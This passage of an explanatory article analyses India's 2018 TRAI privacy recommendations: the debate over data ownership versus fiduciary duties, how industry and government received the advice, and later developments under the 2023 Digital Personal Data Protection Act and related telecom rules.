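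His practical objections are harder to answer. If Sumi photographs Krish with Tania in the background, it is unclear whether Sumi owns the photograph or the people in it do, and whether Krish is the majority owner. Ownership is also unclear when a website's algorithm infers from someone's browsing that he likes football and beaches, since the conclusion is about him but the algorithm produced it. Sengupta saw a related problem with the packets of data that carry a person's name across the internet. A packet is more like the envelope than the letter, and the email provider that made it could plausibly claim a share.

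TRAI had no answer to these cases, even with its idea of "primary rights". The committee could handle them more easily, because several people can have rights over the same data without any of them owning it. Krish and Tania could both be data principals for one photograph. Sumi would be exempt from most of the rules if she had taken it for personal purposes. According to Firstpost, the committee's report also extended the right of correction to profiles that a company had created. The football fan could then correct a mistaken conclusion about himself without proving that he owned it.

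Sengupta concluded that TRAI had made a "category mistake". He thought TRAI and the committee both wanted to give people control over their data, but that TRAI had picked the wrong legal concept. In his view, TRAI's custodians were fiduciaries, and their duties came from trust.

Nearly all the powers that TRAI recommended for users could exist without ownership. Consent, notice and portability all appear in the committee's draft in some form. Deletion is the only one that TRAI explicitly derived from ownership, and the committee left it out. The committee could have rejected ownership and still included deletion, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure without declaring them owners.

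### The case for stating ownership in the law

The day after the committee submitted the draft, Dubey called it a "whimper" and urged the government to adopt TRAI's recommendations instead. His first complaint was that the committee had ignored user ownership. According to Sengupta, Pahwa gave 12 reasons for calling the bill a failure, and this was the first. MediaNama wrote more mildly that the omission "weakens somewhat the foundations" of the bill.

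The problem with Dubey's proposal was that TRAI had not written a law and had left the duties of data controllers and the exceptions for the state to the committee whose work he wanted to reject. He also wanted tougher penalties, but TRAI had not recommended any.

In its comments on the draft, the digital rights group SFLC.in asked for a clause stating that data belongs to the data principal, not the data fiduciary, because the data concerns her and can harm her. It rejected Sengupta's concern about the sale of data and accused the committee of creating a "false dichotomy" between owning data and having rights over it. It understood ownership as legal rights together with complete control.

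That reply doesn't really answer Sengupta's point, because complete control would normally include the power to sell. SFLC.in also wanted people's rights to be as inalienable as possible, so its idea of ownership probably resembled TRAI's. The second half of its proposed clause may be more useful. A law could say that a company does not own personal data just because it collected it, and leave open whether anyone else does. This would block a company's claim without creating a property right that the user could sell.

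SFLC.in also objected that the draft let a person complain about a violation only if it had harmed her or was likely to. It argued that harm such as mental injury is hard to prove, and that the draft's list of harms did not include the loss of privacy itself. This criticism suggests a better argument for ownership, because a landowner can usually sue a trespasser without showing any damage. If TRAI's ownership had worked in the same way, a user could have acted as soon as a company misused her data. But Parliament could have achieved this more simply by removing the harm requirement, and SFLC.in recommended a rights-based law for much the same reason.

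Declaring users the owners of their data would not have settled where it should be stored, since Dubey and SFLC.in agreed about ownership but disagreed about location. Dubey wanted data on Indians to stay in India, and regarded the draft's "serving copy" as a loophole because the original could still be abroad. SFLC.in wanted to abolish the requirement for a copy. It argued that a citizen in control of her data should be free to keep it on a hard drive at home or in an encrypted store in Iceland.

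### How much did the fiduciary duty require?

Like "ownership", the committee's own term, "fiduciary", may have promised too much. Bailey and Goyal (2020), in *Fiduciary relationships as a means to protect privacy*, published on the Leap Blog, asked whether the term had any legal force. They mainly analysed the 2019 bill that succeeded the committee's draft, but much of their criticism also applies to the 2018 version.

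In Indian law, a fiduciary normally owes a duty of loyalty, which means putting the other person's interests first, and a duty to act with reasonable skill. Courts have been reluctant to find fiduciary relationships. They have held, for example, that banks are not fiduciaries of their clients and that merely providing a service does not make someone a fiduciary. Parliament could extend the duty by statute. Two draft American laws took this approach and explicitly designated companies that handle data as fiduciaries.

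The 2019 bill used "fiduciary" only as a defined term. A "data fiduciary" had the duties listed in the bill but did not automatically take on those of a trustee or a doctor. Bailey and Goyal found no general requirement to act in the user's interests. The phrase "best interest" appeared only once, in a provision on children's data. Companies had to process data fairly and reasonably and be open about how they did so, so targeted advertising to adults could continue. Bailey and Goyal judged the term "largely meaningless from a purely legal perspective", although it might influence how courts, companies and the public thought about data.

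The 2018 draft was based on the same duty of fair and reasonable processing. PRS Legislative Research complained that the draft gave no guidance on what "fair and reasonable" meant. The committee had wanted courts and regulators to work out the standard over time, which would have left room for a stronger duty later. But Sengupta and Inc42 described fiduciaries as having to act in the individual's best interests, which was probably more than the draft required.

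Bailey and Goyal noted that Indian contract law has no general requirement of good faith outside insurance, so even the bill's modest duties improved on existing law. But they objected that Europe had imposed similar duties without mentioning fiduciaries, and speculated that the term made the bill look more protective than it was. Matthan praised the vocabulary, but told Business Today that India had had a chance to do something different from the European regulation and had "stuck to" it.

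### Did the committee consider TRAI's advice?

Business Today reported that a few unnamed members of the ten-person committee said the committee had not considered TRAI's recommendation on ownership. Sengupta wrote in response to critics that the committee had preferred a data principal to a data owner "after due deliberation".

The two accounts may be compatible. The committee had been working for nearly a year when TRAI published its advice, and had held public consultations in four cities that January. It could well have debated ownership and rejected it by then, and later ignored advice published shortly before it submitted its own draft. Sengupta did not claim that the committee had examined TRAI's text. His article discusses TRAI's position, but he wrote it after the draft was finished, and he did not mention that TRAI had itself ruled out a complete transfer of rights.

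Inc42 noted reports that the timing of TRAI's recommendations had upset the committee, which feared they would delay the release of its own. If those reports are accurate, the committee noticed TRAI's advice but may have seen it more as a nuisance than as an argument about ownership.

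## How were the recommendations received, and what became of them?

In the days after publication, Sharma defended TRAI's right to make the recommendations. In an interview for Financial Express' *Data privacy* (2018), he said that they did not interfere with the Srikrishna committee's work and that the committee could treat them as input on telecom. "We are not seeking any powers for ourselves," he added. According to Inc42's *Trai Recommendations On Data Privacy Cause Fury In Industry*, he also argued that because TRAI has to protect telecom consumers, the apps, browsers and devices that depend on the telecom industry should be accountable for those consumers' data.

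He also claimed that these businesses were not following any law, and that telecom rules should apply to them until the government produced a framework. The first claim was overstated, because the IT Act already covered them, if thinly. His remark about powers fairly described the recommendations, which left all regulation to the government. But the spam regulation that TRAI released the same week did give it power over phones.

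### Had TRAI gone too far?

Kesari, a technology lawyer, thought that only one of the consultation's four objectives clearly fell within telecom. He thought the exercise looked "a bit like a land grab" and suggested that TRAI might be preparing to step in if Parliament was slow to pass the committee's law. He added that DoT had been discarding TRAI's advice more often as its subjects moved from telecom to the internet. Pahwa wrote that privacy was not really part of TRAI's remit or DoT's, and belonged with MeitY until India had a data protection authority. He reported talk that Sharma might head that authority after leaving TRAI. Pranesh Prakash, whom Sathe quoted, said TRAI wanted to do "quite a bit more" than DoT ought to be doing.

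The charge of a land grab seems slightly overstated, since TRAI's recommendations were not binding. The better objection is the practical one that TRAI sent them to DoT, which could not carry out much of what they proposed. Kesari would have preferred a study of what operators may do with the call records and browsing histories they hold, because the rules on that were unclear. DoT could have written the results into licences.

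All three critics liked parts of the recommendations. Kesari said the encryption proposals would bring telecom networks "out of the stone age". Pahwa welcomed the proposals on deletion, portability and encryption. He also welcomed TRAI's view that data protection rules should bind the government too, which he expected the home ministry to have resisted. Prakash's first impression was that the document "seems good".

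Apar Gupta, a lawyer and co-founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, praised the list of user rights but noted that TRAI had not directly addressed state surveillance. According to Sathe, he also worried that the consent framework might gather everyone's consent requests in a single portal run by the government or regulators, and generate more personal data. This is a serious concern, because a log of someone's permissions can show which lenders and clinics she uses even if it contains none of her financial or medical records. The Reserve Bank's scheme, which TRAI wanted to imitate, licenses several aggregators, which avoids a single portal but still creates the logs.

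### Operators' rules for apps and browsers

Industry was divided much as it had been during the consultation. Rajan Mathews, head of the Cellular Operators Association of India, told Financial Express that operators were happy to see "same service same rule" applied to everyone. The Indian Cellular Association, which represents phone makers, told the paper that TRAI had "crossed the red line drawn by Parliament". According to Inc42, the phone makers Intex and Karbonn said they did not make money from customers' data and warned that compliance costs would raise phone prices.

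The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), which represents online businesses, argued that TRAI was thinking of calls and text messages, and that its rules did not suit companies built on data. It opposed even the proposed work on anonymisation standards, saying that setting them before the committee had finished would be like groping in the dark, according to *Data privacy*, a Business Standard article by Rathee and Jain. Entrackr reported that the two associations also said the limits on metadata and data collection would hurt India's data businesses. They were probably right about some of those businesses, but TRAI had proposed the limits to restrain them.

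Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objected in the most detail. It disputed TRAI's description of the operators' privacy framework as "fairly robust" and thought the licence conditions on monitoring equipment, data location and bulk encryption needed reform even for operators. It feared that TRAI would extend all of these conditions to apps and browsers.

TRAI had proposed to extend only the conditions "for protection of users' privacy". This answers much of Mozilla's complaint, since nobody would naturally describe a duty to install monitoring equipment, or a ban on encryption, as protecting users' privacy. It is a weaker answer to the point about data location, since a ban on exporting data can plausibly be called a privacy measure.

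The wording was also a weak safeguard because TRAI had not specified which conditions it meant. Mathews, who wanted the rules extended, expected them to cover "national security and privacy norms", so he had read the proposal broadly, as an opponent had.

Mozilla also liked parts of the document, commending the proposal to let users delete pre-installed apps and welcoming the disclosure of security vulnerabilities. But it wanted TRAI to call for the repeal of the ban on bulk encryption, not just ask DoT to re-examine its encryption standards. It also thought Parliament should put basic rights into law before anyone built a technical system for consent.

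### The government's response

Aruna Sundararajan, the civil servant who headed DoT, called the recommendations "very substantive, timely, and valuable". She told Rathee and Jain that DoT would start examining the proposals in its own domain and that the committee would take up the rest. Entrackr described a similar division, with DoT handling matters under the Telegraph Act and MeitY those under the IT Act.

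Unnamed officials were less receptive. Some told Financial Express that DoT was unlikely to act on the recommendations, because it had not asked for them, and would send them to the committee. A MeitY official said TRAI's plan for interim rules "doesn't make sense", since the rules would have no legal mandate. SFLC.in's *Privacy, Security and Ownership of Data in the Telecom Sector* records that DoT declined to take up the recommendations for the time being and referred them to the committee.

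The referral came too late to matter much, since the committee submitted its draft nine days after the Financial Express report. But Sundararajan was on the committee, so at least one member knew what TRAI had recommended.

The formal outcome is hard to establish. The Department of Telecommunications (DoT) marks the recommendations "Completed" in a list of TRAI's advice since 1999, but it marks all 137 entries that way. One entry is a set of radio spectrum recommendations that TRAI issued four days after its privacy advice. According to TRAI's list of its recent recommendations, DoT sent that set back for reconsideration in July 2025, so "Completed" doesn't mean that DoT accepted the advice, or even that it had finished with it. TRAI's own status table separates accepted from rejected advice, but it goes back only to October 2019. Neither record shows that DoT accepted any of the 24 privacy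 recommendations.

TRAI later retreated from applying the rules for telecom operators to apps. On 14 September 2020, about two weeks before Sharma's term ended, it advised that the privacy and security of internet calling and messaging services needed no regulatory intervention for the moment. The advice covered the services that operators had most wanted regulated, but not phones or operating systems.

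### Sharma's Aadhaar number

On 28 July 2018, the day after the committee submitted its draft, Sharma posted his 12-digit Aadhaar number on Twitter and challenged people to show how they could use it to harm him. He wanted to prove that the number was harmless on its own. People soon posted what they said were his mobile number, home address, date of birth and income tax number, and a few sent one rupee to his bank account. UIDAI replied that such details were already available elsewhere and that nobody had taken them from its database. Sharma maintained that he had suffered no harm. Within days, UIDAI advised the public not to publish their numbers or issue similar challenges.

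The episode drew attention away from the committee's draft and back to Aadhaar, and it gave Sharma's critics a reason to doubt his judgment on privacy. It settled little, because Sharma asked for proof of harm, while his critics showed how easily strangers could assemble scattered details about one person.

Sharma's challenge also fitted poorly with TRAI's recommendations on user ownership. Taking someone's property wrongs them even if they suffer no further loss, but he asked only about harm, which was much the same focus as in the committee's draft.

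### Data protection law since 2018

MeitY revised the committee's draft, and the government introduced it in Parliament in December 2019. A joint committee of both houses studied the bill for two years and proposed more than 80 changes. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022. Future of Privacy Forum's *Are we there yet?* attributed the withdrawal partly to disputes over cross-border data, social media and exemptions for the state, and partly to the number of unrelated subjects added to the bill. One of these was a recommendation to regulate makers of devices that collect personal data. TRAI had also wanted devices regulated, but that doesn't show the joint committee took the idea from TRAI.

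Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, and MeitY notified the rules under it in November 2025. The Act keeps the Srikrishna committee's terms, "data principal" and "data fiduciary", and does not make anyone the owner of personal data.

The government is bringing the Act into force in stages. The provisions setting up a Data Protection Board took effect at once, and those on registering consent managers were to follow a year later, in November 2026. Most individual rights and company duties begin only in May 2027. Indian phone users therefore still depend largely on the IT Act and the 2011 rules, more than eight years after TRAI called the existing framework insufficient.

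The Act comes closest to TRAI's recommendations on consent. Consent must be specific, informed and given by a clear affirmative action, which should rule out pre-ticked boxes. Users can read the request in English or any of 22 Indian languages, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The Act includes an example much like TRAI's torch app, in which a user agrees to give a telemedicine app her contact list. Her consent does not cover the contacts, because the app doesn't need them to provide telemedicine.

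The Act is closer to TRAI's position on deletion than to the committee's. People will be able to have their data erased unless the company needs it for the original purpose or has to keep it by law. But the 2025 rules also require companies to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year, in case the state needs them. An operator may therefore have to keep a former subscriber's browsing history for that long, even if its licence allows earlier deletion.

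The Act's duty to report breaches is stronger than anything TRAI or the committee proposed. A company must inform the Board and every affected person without delay, and send the Board a fuller report within 72 hours. But the Act omits data portability, which the 2019 bill included.

These resemblances do not show that TRAI influenced the Act, since Parliament could have adopted all of these provisions without TRAI's advice. European law already required affirmative consent and provided for erasure. The Act's consent managers resemble TRAI's proposed consent framework, but TRAI had borrowed that idea from MeitY and the Reserve Bank, and MeitY wrote the rules.

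### Sharing telecom records by consent

TRAI returned to the consent framework under a later chairman. Its recommendations on data centres, issued on 18 November 2022, included two proposals on "Data Ethics and Ownership". TRAI wanted the telecom sector to adopt the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a general design for sharing data by consent. The account aggregators that TRAI had admired in 2018 are the financial version of DEPA.

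The first proposal, 6.39, concerned the "know your customer" (KYC) records that operators must collect to identify their customers. Nagar (2025), in *TRAI reworks data-sharing proposal for telecom KYC*, explained that the proposal would let subscribers share these records securely, particularly when moving a phone number to another operator. For example, a customer leaving Airtel for Jio could tell Airtel to send Jio the identity details it had already verified. Proposal 6.40 would eventually connect this system to the account aggregator network, so people could share telecom and financial data through the same consent system.

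After nearly three years, DoT asked TRAI on 29 August 2025 to reconsider both proposals, according to the covering letter to TRAI's *Response to DoT's Back Reference dated 29.08.2025* (2025). DoT argued that sharing KYC records between operators would contradict the existing process for moving a number and would face regulatory barriers.

TRAI replied on 17 November. It accepted that a DoT platform was already being used to match customers' details when they moved their numbers. But it pointed to newer measures, including draft rules that would allow operators to disclose data with consent, as signs that the government was moving towards TRAI's position. It then widened recommendation 6.39, asking the government to create a consent-based system for sharing and validating data across telecom, not only for customers changing operators. It repeated 6.40 unchanged because DoT had given no specific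 reason for rejecting it.

TRAI's reply only partly answers DoT's objection, since draft rules cannot remove a barrier that exists now. But the objection was not final, because the government makes those rules and can change them. TRAI also had a stronger case than in 2018, because this time it began with records that operators hold and DoT regulates. If the government agreed, telecom customers would get a limited form of the portability that the DPDP Act leaves out. They would also face more of the risk that Apar Gupta had described, since Nagar reported that the combined system could carry credit histories as well as phone records. According to its list up to November 2026, TRAI has issued no further recommendation on the subject.

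### Encryption, metadata and pre-installed apps

The 2024 version of DoT's licence for operators still banned bulk encryption, six years after TRAI asked for a review of encryption standards. The 2025 data protection rules push companies to encrypt personal data or protect it by similar means, such as masking. This will help protect the customer records that operators store, but it does not lift the licence's ban on bulk encryption in their networks.

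In 2024, the government issued telecom cyber security rules that gave it more access to metadata. It can now demand traffic data from operators, though not the content of messages. Rediff's *Privacy Concerns Raised on Telecom Cyber Security Norms* reported in July 2025 that a parliamentary panel had raised privacy concerns and wanted DoT to define the rules' vague terms. TRAI's 2018 advice would not have prevented this access, because it dealt only with companies' use of metadata.

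On 28 November 2025, DoT issued an order that directly conflicted with one of TRAI's recommendations. It required phone makers to pre-install Sanchar Saathi, a government app for reporting fraud and blocking stolen phones, within 90 days and to ensure that users could not disable or restrict its functions. Opposition politicians and privacy groups protested that the government could use the app for surveillance. The communications minister said that users would be free to delete it, and on 3 December the government dropped the requirement.

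A phone works without Sanchar Saathi, so the order as written conflicted with TRAI's 2018 advice on deleting pre-installed apps. The government backed down, which removed the conflict, but TRAI's advice was not the reason. The government's stated reason was that so many people were already installing the app voluntarily.
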